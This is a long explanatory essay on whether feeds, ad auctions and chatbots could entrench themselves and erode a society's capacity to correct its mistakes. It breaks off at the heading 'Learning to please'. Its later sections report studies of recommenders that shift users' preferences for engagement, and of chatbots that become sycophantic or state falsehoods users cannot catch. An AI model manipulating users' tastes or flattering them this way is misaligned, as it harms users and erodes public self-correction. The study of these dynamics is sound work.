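# Could commercial persuasion systems entrench themselves without anyone intending it?

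## What would it mean for commercial persuasion to become entrenched?

A commercial persuasion system is software that a company runs for profit to predict what people will do and to influence it by selecting or writing what they see. Examples include ranked social media feeds, the auctions that place online advertisements and, increasingly, chatbots. Most of their effects are ordinary, such as someone buying shoes, watching another video or renewing a subscription. But some writers on AI worry that competition among these systems might wear down a society's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes, and that the damage might last, even though no government, company or person wanted it.

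Entrenchment is the process by which an arrangement becomes harder to remove the longer it lasts. Whether commercial persuasion systems could entrench themselves depends first on how they work and where their money comes from.

### A feed, an auction and a chatbot

A ranked feed is the list of posts or videos that a user sees on opening a service such as X, Instagram or TikTok. The software that chooses and orders the items is a recommender system. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed in January 2026, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, went through it. The software first collects candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before. It discards duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that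 this user will take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, sharing and lingering, but also blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here each p is a predicted probability and each w is a weight the company chose, positive for welcome actions and negative for blocks and reports. The system then makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

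The company's commercial judgment enters through the weights. Twitter disclosed some of them in 2023, but X did not publish them in 2026. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), worked out from a file in the 2023 release that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75. On likes and replies alone, a post that 10% of users would like and 0.1% would reply to scores 0.05 + 0.027, or about 0.08. A post that only 2% would like but 1% would reply to scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28, so it ranks far higher. No term in the sum measures whether a post is true. But the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want.

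Engagement means measured use of a service, such as replies, clicks, viewing time and return visits. It brings in money indirectly, through advertisers who buy space among the posts. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of it, or about 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. A feed that holds people for longer can increase the number of ads shown, and an advertising system that is better at finding likely buyers can raise the price of each ad.

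An advertising system selects which advertiser gets each space, usually by auction. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Advertisers set a maximum bid, and the guide suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click. In the textbook form of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by an estimate of how well the ad fits the moment. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. If one shoe shop bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3, the first wins by 2.0 to 1.5 and pays $3. Better prediction is therefore worth money to both the auction's owner and the advertiser. But the advertiser pays for a view or a click, whether the ad changed the person's mind or reached someone who was about to buy the shoes anyway.

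A chatbot writes what the user sees, and its owner has more than one source of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, usage fees from software developers, and advertising. Advertising is new. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI would begin testing ads for American users who pay nothing or $8 a month. By the end of August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI says the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an ad-selection system that runs separately from the one that writes replies.

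If that is right, no advertiser pays for the content of an answer. Commercial pressure on the answers is indirect, because people who enjoy them come back, renew their subscriptions and see more ads. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on what might follow if AI becomes very good at changing minds, argues that training on customers' feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and entrench their existing misconceptions, "even if no actor is deliberately trying to build persuasive systems". In chatbots, this tendency is usually called sycophancy.

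### What a society needs in order to correct itself

Collective self-correction is a society's ability to detect its errors, argue about them and change course. Suppose a popular herbal supplement damages the liver. Somebody has to notice, perhaps a doctor who sees a fourth odd blood test in a month and wonders what the patients have in common. The people who take the supplement have to find out. They and others must be able to disagree openly, since the doctor may be mistaken and the manufacturer may have good evidence in its favor. Then somebody has to act. Customers can stop buying the supplement, injured patients can sue, and voters can elect a government that tightens the rules on supplements.

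Commercial persuasion systems could hinder or help at each of these points. A feed might bury the doctor's post because few people would reply to it, or show it to a million readers in an afternoon. Advertising might keep sales up for years after the first warnings. A chatbot might reassure a worried customer who clearly wants reassurance, or it might link the customer's symptoms to the supplement and suggest a blood test.

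*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) puts the capacity to correct error at the centre of AI safety. It argues that the most consequential failure may be the erosion of the means by which people and institutions "detect, contest, and correct error", rather than one catastrophic output from an AI system. A modest rate of mistakes does little harm when those means work well, but the same rate can add up to institutional fragility when they are weak. The argument rests on reasoning, not measurement, but it identifies the right thing to measure, because the share of a society's beliefs that are true today is not a reliable guide to how well it corrects the false ones.

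Open argument is not enough either. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about populations of AI agents, borrows a point from social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things: criticism adds to collective knowledge only where institutions both allow challenges and respond to new evidence. People could argue freely about the supplement for ten years, but if no buyer, judge or minister responded, the society would not have corrected anything.

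### A company, a practice or a belief

The phrase "entrenched commercial persuasion" could refer to three different things, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the others.

The first is a company, which is entrenched when rivals, customers and regulators can no longer easily dislodge it. The second is a business practice that many companies may share, such as ordering posts by predicted engagement or selling clicks by auction. The third is a public belief, such as widespread but mistaken confidence in the supplement.

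Twitter shows that a practice can continue after both the brand and the code have been replaced. The service is now called X, and its 2023 ranking software has given way to a model adapted from Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. PPC Land reports that the new system no longer uses any hand-made rules about what makes a post relevant. Yet both versions estimate the probability of each thing a user might do with a post, weight the estimates and add them up. Twitter is an imperfect example of a practice outlasting a company, because the service itself continued under its new name and never went bankrupt.

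A practice can also spread to very different kinds of companies. When OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT, it adopted the second-price auction, which MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes as common across digital advertising. If Meta closed tomorrow, its advertisers could bid elsewhere. Not every chatbot company has followed OpenAI. Fortune noted that two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

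The difference matters for remedies because a penalty falls on a company and may not change what that company or its competitors do. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta took a $10 billion charge for a settlement with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Its payments should total about $18 billion over a decade, but the amount depends partly on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. That condition suggests that the states wanted to change more than one company's conduct.

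The link between entrenched persuasion and entrenched public belief is even looser. An engagement-ranked feed could last for a century while the opinions it carried changed every month. People might also go on recommending the supplement to their children after the advertising for it stopped. In some formal models, people and chatbots that learn from one another settle on a false belief together. The belief that matters most to the larger worry is probably one about the systems themselves, such as that they do no harm or that nobody could run them differently, because a society that was sure of this would not look for the error.

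### Lock-in and path dependence

Writers on the long-term future often use a stronger term, lock-in. The most careful definition comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make possible. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to such AI. On their definition, some feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if two things hold:

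- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

The simplest example is human extinction. The probabilities in the definition are those of an imaginary observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats things such as the weather as random. To apply the definition to feeds, suppose a thousand societies all have advertising-funded feeds today. If three centuries from now some have abolished the feeds, some have reformed them and some have kept them, then the feeds were not locked in. If nearly all have kept them, although the same societies could have gone many different ways when the feeds were new, then lock-in happened at some point between those two times.

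Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman contrast this with the account of the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. They object that "impossible" has to mean impossible for somebody, and it is often unclear who should count and which options they have. They admit that their own definition does not separate a rash decision that fixes the future from a thoughtful society's settled view, which that society remains willing to revise. This is a serious weakness when the definition is applied to commercial persuasion. A public that had examined advertising-funded feeds for fifty years and chosen to keep them might satisfy the definition just as well as one that had lost the means to reconsider. Only the second has suffered the harm at issue, so a test of lock-in needs to be paired with a test of collective self-correction.

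In the paper's account, a feature can also be stable against some causes of change but not others. For example, an advertising practice might easily survive customer dissatisfaction but not an act of parliament.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill starts from path dependence, where an outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone another way. He calls it persistent when the effects are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is likely to be. He thinks this definition is the best available, though he finds the word awkward.

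MacAskill prefers the longer phrase for several reasons. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, which leaves out cases where powerful people could change things but never do. Defining it as persistence alone also works poorly. A loose standard of persistence includes too much, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its conditions keep changing even though the cycle continues. An early event may also shape everything that follows without any single arrangement surviving. And no sharp line divides lock-in from ordinary path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

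Two of these reasons fit commercial persuasion closely. The managers of a feed could change its weights at any time, so entrenchment depends on whether they ever would. And a market in which companies rise and collapse every few years, but all make money the same way, is much like MacAskill's boom and bust.

### Years, generations, for ever

How bad an arrangement is depends greatly on how long it lasts. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", one of the cases in *AGI and Lock-in*, lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century. MacAskill points to the American Constitution, whose liberal values have persisted in modified but recognisable form for more than 250 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reserve the term "global value lock-in" for cases that last at least millions of years.

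A damaging practice that lasts for some years can spoil an election or one generation's adolescence, but people who remember how things were before can still argue for going back. After a few generations nobody remembers, and the skills and institutions that an alternative would need may also be gone. That is much worse, but recovery may still be possible, though slow and difficult. An outcome is irrecoverable only if there is no realistic route back. Ranked feeds are roughly two decades old, so none has yet lasted a human lifetime.

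Short entrenchment can in principle grow into long entrenchment. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40. This is called "lock-in escape velocity". These leaders, however, are trying to stay in power, and the tools that might make their rule permanent, such as AGI-enforced institutions, are very different from selling advertising. If nobody intends the result, each period of entrenchment would have to strengthen the next as a side effect.

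### The argument in five premises

The claim that commercial persuasion could entrench itself, and do lasting damage to collective self-correction, rests on five premises.

1. **Markets reward influence.** Companies whose systems are better at changing what people do or think earn more than companies whose systems are worse at it.
2. **The influence works and lasts.** The systems do change behaviour or belief, and the change does not fade as soon as the person looks away.
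3. **Users and rivals cannot easily displace it.** People who dislike the arrangement find it hard to leave, and competitors who offer something better find it hard to grow.
4. **It damages the means of correction.** The influence reaches beyond purchases and viewing habits, and weakens noticing, spreading the news, open disagreement or action.
5. **Nothing outside breaks the cycle.** No court, legislature, new technology or foreign example interrupts it.

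None of the five mentions a plan. Everyone involved may intend only to sell advertising or to please a customer.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 fails if companies make their money by predicting what people already want, or if customers pay more for accurate advice than for flattery. Evidence against premise 2 would include an ad that reached only people who were going to buy the product anyway, or a change of opinion that vanished within a week. Premise 3 can be false of every individual company but still true of the practice, because users may switch feeds as often as they like and find that every one is ranked by engagement.

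Premise 4 would fail if the systems were very good at selling shoes but had no effect on courts, newspapers or elections. The opposite could even be true. Forethought has sketched AI tools that would flag misleading content wherever readers saw it and show how accurate the source of a claim had been in the past, and companies might find that such tools sell. Premise 5 would fail if a single law proved effective.

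The argument needs all five premises, so its conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If, for illustration, each premise has a probability of 0.8 given that the ones before it are true, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.5 each, it is about 0.03. These low figures apply only to the full conclusion, and considerable harm can remain even if a premise fails. If only premise 4 is false, society has a very profitable industry that it cannot dislodge, but it can still see its own mistakes. If only premise 5 is false, society's ability to correct itself is damaged until something interrupts the process, which could take a year or a generation.

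## How can a harmful arrangement persist when nobody wants it?

Economists have described at least three ways a harmful arrangement can last when nobody wants it: selection among firms, increasing returns and the collective trap. Any of these can keep it in place even though we would expect customers to drift away or a competitor to make money by offering something better.

### Selection among firms

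Two hypothetical video services start at the same size and spend their profits on growth. The managers of one tune its feed for viewing time, perhaps because they believe that people watch what they value. The managers of the other want their users to go to bed at a reasonable hour. If the first service grows by 10% a year and the second by 5%, the first has about 72% of their combined audience after 20 years and 91% after 50. The typical viewer now stays up late, even though nobody at either company has changed their mind.

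For this to happen, firms have to differ, the differences have to affect how fast they grow, and firms have to keep their habits as they grow. Copying speeds up the process, since the managers of the smaller service can see where the audience is going. A similar process happens inside each company. A team shows randomly chosen users one of two versions of a notification, keeps the version that brings more of them back, and tests a different feature the next week. After a few hundred tests, the service may exploit a human weakness that no one on the team could identify.

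The essay on AI persuasion quoted in the previous section gives an example from Facebook, based on a leaked report that the essay describes as slightly dubious. According to the report, most people who ran troll farms, which are networks of pages operated under false identities, wanted money and had little interest in politics. They posted whatever drew the most engagement. Misinformation and divisive material often did, so they posted more of it over time.

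Chatbot makers can select for attention too. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed at Microsoft, whose designers optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. In their own study, the developers reported an average of 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between two people. A target like this doesn't specify what users will come to believe.

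Selection favours profitable practices, whether or not they cause harm. If viewers tired of a service that kept them up until two in the morning, its competitor would win. A very profitable company can also ignore competitive pressure for years. And if subscriptions began to earn more than advertising, selection would start to favour different designs. So selection can preserve a practice however many companies go bankrupt, but only while the practice is profitable.

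### Increasing returns

An option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone uses it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side wins, and the winning side need not be the better one.

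The mathematics is easier to see in a model where someone adds a black or white ball to an urn at each step, and the probability of black depends on the fraction of black balls already there. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a review of this model, credits Arthur and his colleagues Ermoliev and Kaniovskii with discovering it in 1983, independently of two other groups.

Let a black ball stand for a company that ranks its feed by engagement and a white ball for one that does not. Suppose that with b black and w white balls in the urn, the next one is black with probability b²/(b² + w²). Start with one of each:

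- The first newcomer is black or white with equal probability. Say it is black, which makes the count 2 to 1.
- The next is black with probability 4/5. If it is, the count is 3 to 1.
- The one after that is black with probability 9/10, and then, at 4 to 1, with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

A white ball at the second step would have brought the count back to 2 to 2 and the odds back to even. But there is about a 54% chance that every later ball, forever, matches the first ball added.

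Without the squares, the probability of black would be the fraction of black balls, and the same run would have gone 2/3, 3/4, 4/5. Both colours would then keep turning up for ever, and the mixture could settle anywhere between almost all white and almost all black. One option takes everything only if popularity attracts newcomers more than proportionally.

Arthur's economic model adds people with preferences. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A 3 points more than B, the other half value B 3 points more than A, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Buyers arrive in random order. While the totals are close, everyone buys the technology they prefer. But once A happens to lead by 4 buyers, even people who prefer B get more value from A, so every later buyer chooses A. On average, one technology or the other reaches that lead after 16 buyers.

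A government's options depend on when it acts. A tax of 2 points on A would send the people who like B back to B if it were imposed when A leads by 4, but it would change nobody's choice when A leads by 50. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the paper, warns that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge a technology that has won in this way.

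The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur's 1983 paper appeared, says it is not the most efficient or practical layout, yet nearly every keyboard in the Western world has it. Typists learn QWERTY because offices use it, which gives offices a reason to keep buying it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990. They argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak and came partly from tests connected with August Dvorak himself. They also argued that if another standard is much better, somebody can profit from organising the switch. An employer who retrains its typists, for example, keeps the benefit of faster typing whatever other offices do. An inferior standard may survive when the gain from switching is smaller than the cost, in which case staying is no great mistake, but it should rarely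 survive when the gain is large.

This answer works well for keyboards but less well for feeds, because it assumes that whoever pays for the change can collect the gain. If engagement ranking made public argument worse, the damage would fall on everyone, including people who never open an app, and a company with a better feed could not charge them for the improvement.

Increasing returns may also entrench a practice without entrenching any company. Advertisers already have staff and software for buying clicks at auction, so clicks will be the easiest thing for a new service to sell, as OpenAI may have found. Arthur's model implies that the dominance of advertising-funded feeds is poor evidence that they are the best option, though it doesn't show that they are worse than the alternatives.

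### The collective trap

In a collective trap, each person uses a product because others use it, although they would all prefer that it did not exist. Suppose two friends are each deciding whether to use an app. If neither uses it, neither gains or loses anything. If both use it, each is worse off by $20. If only one uses it, that person gains $10, while the other misses plans and jokes shared there and is worse off by $60. Each friend is better off using the app whatever the other does, so both use it and end up $20 worse off than if neither had.

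If an economist asked either user how much they would have to be paid to quit alone, the answer would be $40, because they would lose $60 by quitting alone and $20 by staying. Taken at face value, that answer suggests that the app makes its users better off.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether TikTok and Instagram work like this. In a 2023 online experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, they asked users to value a four-week break in three scenarios: leaving while everyone else stayed, leaving when the researchers had also offered other participating students at the same university money to leave, and leaving together with all the participating students.

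For the questions about a student's own account, a computer would draw a sum of real money. A student who had named a lower price could take the sum and leave, so overstating the price could only make them miss an offer they would have liked. For the last question, the researchers said they would let one student, picked at random, decide for everyone, and would pay the others what they had asked for. According to the 2023 working paper of the same title, the campus-wide break would go ahead only if the team recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at 45% on average.

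The averages for current users, from the team's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), were as follows.

| Four-week break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leave when others are also asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Users who place a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

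Including students who did not use the platforms raised the average payment for a collective break to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. The researchers also asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

The researchers also ran the experiment on navigation apps, where missing out should hardly matter. Students still placed a positive value on those apps when the question was about everyone giving them up, and only 5% said they would rather live in a world without them. The difference between the two experiments is hard to explain by supposing that students simply dislike technology companies, or that they voted for the break because their friends would be paid.

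The dollar figures are less reliable than the pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to share their account names and take part, and some of those who refused said they did not want to be cut off from their friends. The main sample in the working paper included only 25 students who did not use Instagram. The TikTok answers also seem inconsistent, since 60% of its users placed a negative value on its existence but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. This may be because some people would like a month's break on their campus but would not want the app abolished.

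The experiment still bears directly on Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. Many users would pay for the gain from leaving, but most of that gain disappears if they leave alone. Somebody would have to sell leaving to a whole group of friends at once. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, to try this by working with retailers and other firms to get people to spend time away from social media together. Bursztyn and colleagues call its prospects an open question. They also doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would necessarily help, which suggests that the trap can keep a kind of product in use even when no single company's position is secure.

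But the students were worried about missing out on their friends' lives, and nobody asked them whether TikTok made their country worse at noticing its mistakes. The result supports the premise that users cannot easily displace an arrangement they dislike, but it is not evidence for or against the premise about damage to collective self-correction. It may also apply poorly to chatbots, because people mostly use them alone.

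### From feeds to persuasive AI

Between 2020 and 2023, several writers applied this kind of reasoning to AI that changes minds. They relied mainly on selection.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) treats ideologies rather than companies as the competitors. Groups that use AI to keep their members and win new ones grow at the expense of groups that do not. Large groups also benefit from increasing returns, because they have more money and data for building these tools, and the tools improve with use. On this account, the likely result is fewer ideologies with a firmer hold on their followers.

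Kokotajlo expected the change to be gradual and to do real but not massive damage to public reasoning. He put a 5% chance on the problem mattering more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend. His evidence that the decline had already begun is thin, mostly an impression that public reasoning had got worse over the previous decade despite Google search and Wikipedia.

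The 2021 essay on AI persuasion mentioned earlier explains why companies might train on people's approval without wanting a persuasive system. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them costs much less than hiring an expert to check whether it was right. But the essay describes the effects of existing social media as probably overblown, and puts the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

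Burtell and Woodside argue that AI systems can change people's beliefs without their designers intending it. Their example is the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though nobody at Google had meant the chatbot to convince him of this. They also note that a chatbot will lose customers if it states obvious falsehoods, but may lose none if its customers cannot catch them. If companies reward their systems for stating such undetected falsehoods, people might come to hold beliefs that make them "more predictable or profitable consumers".

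That possibility is the closest of the three to the worry about commercial persuasion, but it is a conditional claim about incentives and gives little indication of how strong the influence would be. In Kokotajlo's version, unlike the other two, the groups that adopt the tools intend to persuade, though they don't intend the wider damage.

### A wrong to someone, or a fault in the whole

Political philosophers who write about automated influence distinguish two kinds of criticism. An interactional criticism is that one party wrongs another, as when a company deceives a user about what it will do with their data. A structural criticism concerns the combined result of millions of dealings, especially who ends up with the power, knowledge and money. That result can be bad even if every dealing was fair.

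A company may need data from only a fifth of a population to train a model that makes sensitive guesses about the rest. Suppose everyone in that fifth agreed freely. The company can still guess the secrets of the other four-fifths, even if they share only what a service needs to run. Since no individual can protect themselves by refusing, it makes little sense to treat privacy as a series of individual choices.

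The collective trap works in much the same way. Students as a group can end up worse off even if TikTok cheats none of them. So a remedy that works one user at a time, such as a clearer consent form, would leave the trap in place.

Structural faults can be hard for a society to correct. Someone whom a company has defrauded can press a claim against it even if the public is indifferent. No individual has a similar claim to a particular distribution of power or knowledge, so people have to argue about that and decide it together. If commercial persuasion damages public argument, it damages the means by which a society would decide to change how commercial persuasion works.

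### "Without any actor intending it"

"Without anyone intending it" can describe several different situations. People build feeds deliberately, so the unintended part must be either the social harm or the persistence of the arrangement that causes it.

Suppose first that a company's engineers give replies a higher weight because replies bring people back, and don't know that this pushes angry posts up the feed. The claim then holds in full, because the engineers intended engagement and nobody aimed at the harm, knew about it or protected its source. Such ignorance is most believable when a practice is new, and less believable once a company has studied its own product. The leaked troll-farm report, for example, says that Facebook had acknowledged in internal analyses that misinformation and divisive content were more likely to attract high engagement.

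Suppose the managers have read such an analysis and carry on because a rival would otherwise take their users. They still don't aim at the harm, and they would be delighted if it vanished without hurting their business. But they now contribute to it knowingly, and "unintended" starts to sound like an excuse. Selection helps explain why knowing about the harm may change so little. A manager who is alone in acting on that knowledge loses users to one who does not, although that hardly makes either of them blameless.

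In other cases, a company works to keep the arrangement going. Bursztyn and colleagues observe that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who do not use its product, without improving the product. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, X blocks full threads, and Meta limited how well its services worked with Vine, a rival video app. Companies may also lobby against new rules.

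A company can do all this to protect its revenue without wanting a confused or ill-informed public, so the harm may be unintended even though the persistence is intended. The arrangement can still be said to have entrenched itself if it would have lasted without anyone defending it. If TikTok showed its comments to everyone tomorrow and students stayed because their friends were there, the trap would be enough to explain their staying. If a practice would collapse within a year of the lobbying ending, then somebody's intention was sustaining it, and it did not entrench itself.

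The same company may pass through all of these situations, starting in ignorance, learning what its product does and later hiring people to defend it. A practice can therefore begin without anyone intending its effects and survive because people deliberately protect it. Deliberate defence is easier for a society to correct than a pure trap in one respect, because a court has a defendant it can order to stop.

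## Do systems rewarded for clicks and sales learn to change the people who use them?

Suppose two advertisers want the same space in a feed, and each pays only when someone clicks. The first bids $2 a click, and the software predicts that 1% of the people who see its ad will click, so the ad is worth 2 cents a view. The second bids only $1, but the software predicts that 3% will click, so its ad is worth 3 cents a view and wins the space.

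The company running the auction can earn more by predicting responses better. If its software had estimated the second ad's response rate at 1.5%, the company would have given the space to an ad worth a cent less. It can also earn more by raising response rates. If the posts around the ads made people more willing to buy, and both response rates rose by half, the same two ads would be worth 3 cents and 4.5 cents. The formula gives an ad the same value whether the software found a high response rate or caused it.

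Under a second-price rule like the one in ChatGPT's auction, the winner in this example pays only 67 cents a click, or 2 cents a view. If only the winning ad becomes more tempting, its advertiser pays less per click and the company still earns 2 cents a view. The company earns more when users also become more likely to click the runner-up's ad. So each advertiser profits from making its own ad more persuasive, while the company profits from users who respond to ads in general.

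### One session or twenty

Whether software rewarded for changing people will change them depends largely on how far ahead it optimizes. A short-sighted system picks whatever has the highest predicted response in the current session, while a planning system also accounts for later sessions.

Suppose both can choose between two items for a user who will visit 20 times. Item A earns 1.0 each time and leaves the user unchanged. Item B earns 0.8, but each showing has a 10% chance of creating a habit, and a user with the habit is worth 3 per session from then on. Showing A every time earns 20. For B, the chance that no habit has formed before session t is 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so on average that session earns:

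0.8 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ + 3 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ⁻¹)

Over 20 sessions, B adds up to about 40.7, twice as much as A. B is already ahead after three sessions, by 3.04 to 3.00. The short-sighted system still shows A all 20 times, because A's 1.0 is more than B's 0.8.

Short-sightedness only partly protects the user here, because recommenders also have to show some items whose appeal is uncertain, to learn what people like. If the short-sighted system showed B at random in one session out of 20, about 10% of users would pick up the habit within 20 sessions, compared with 88% if it showed B every time. B would then earn 3 from those users, so the system would show it to them at every visit, even though it isn't designed to create habits.

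The arithmetic would be the same whether the habit was gambling or learning the guitar.

### Predictions that come true because someone made them

The idea that a prediction can alter its target predates machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, without sudden jumps.

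A feed can reach such a forecast by retraining. Suppose a user would watch 40% of cooking videos without any encouragement. The feed promotes these videos more strongly when it predicts a higher viewing rate, which makes the actual rate 40% plus half the prediction. A prediction of 40% therefore produces a rate of 60%. The company retrains its model on that result and predicts 60%, which produces 70%, and the next round produces 75%. With further retraining, the prediction and the rate converge on 80%. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change people and their behaviour is then used to retrain the system.

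*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, built a theory of machine learning around such loops. In this theory a model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Under certain conditions, retraining closes in on a stable model at a steady rate:

gap after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × gap at the start

Here ε measures how far people's behaviour shifts when the model changes, β measures how strongly that shift alters the slope of the error, and γ measures how sharply the error curves around its lowest point. If the model in the cooking example minimises squared error, the ratio is one half, so each retraining halves the gap, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. Retraining may never settle if people react too strongly.

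Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a company collects while using a stable model give the company no reason to change it. In the cooking example, engineers would see a user who watches 80% of cooking videos and a model that predicts 80%. They would have to stop promoting the videos to find out about the original 40%. In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same behaviour, so the user would then go straight back to 40%, though real habits may not reverse so easily.

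Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also give names to the two ways of predicting well. A new model's error, once in use, has two parts:

error in use = error on people as they are + change in error from the model's effect on people

Reducing the first part is learning, and reducing the second is steering. A company that looks only at the total cannot tell which it has done. Accurate predictions also don't show that the effect on people was harmless. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but found that such predictions are often undesirable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they induce, which a model could do and still leave people worse off.

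### Hidden incentives and induced preferences

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that whether ordinary software starts steering people without being asked to can depend on the training method, even when the goal stays the same. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve the system's score but the training method does not lead the system to learn to do so.

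One of their tests is a game in which software plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Software that learns only from the current round's score should never cooperate, and ordinary versions of such software almost never did.

The researchers then added a second layer of selection, called population-based training. It runs many copies of the software at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the settings. Each copy still learned only from the current round. But copies that happened to cooperate scored better when the worst were replaced, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

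Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had programmed users to change in this way, so the result is evidence about software, not people. Moving each learner to a different environment before it could benefit from its earlier actions had worked as a remedy in the simple tests, but it did not work well in the news service.

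Companies can add this second layer by hand. Suppose engineers build a short-sighted recommender, try several versions for a month each, and keep the one with the most returning users. The tests would select for effects on people that the recommender itself is not designed to pursue. The repeated trials of notifications from the previous section could work the same way.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that plan ahead, again in simulation. They placed users' tastes on a circle and made choices more predictable in some parts of it, which made users there easier to engage. The planning system earned 7.49 points of engagement per user, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one, and drew users' tastes into a narrow band. The short-sighted system pulled tastes the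 same way, but less strongly.

The researchers also calculated how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes. The short-sighted system scored 1.99 on this measure and the planning system scored −0.08, so the planning system's feed was worth almost nothing to users by those tastes.

When Carroll and colleagues penalised the planning system for shifting tastes, its score on that measure rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28. They call the drop slight, although it is about 30%. Few advertising businesses would accept that loss, especially if a rival could skip the penalty and grow faster.

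The researchers chose a setting where planning would lead to manipulation, and they wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Planning was already moving into commercial use by 2022. The researchers cited work by YouTube, Meta and others on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and can take later rewards into account.

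### Learning to please

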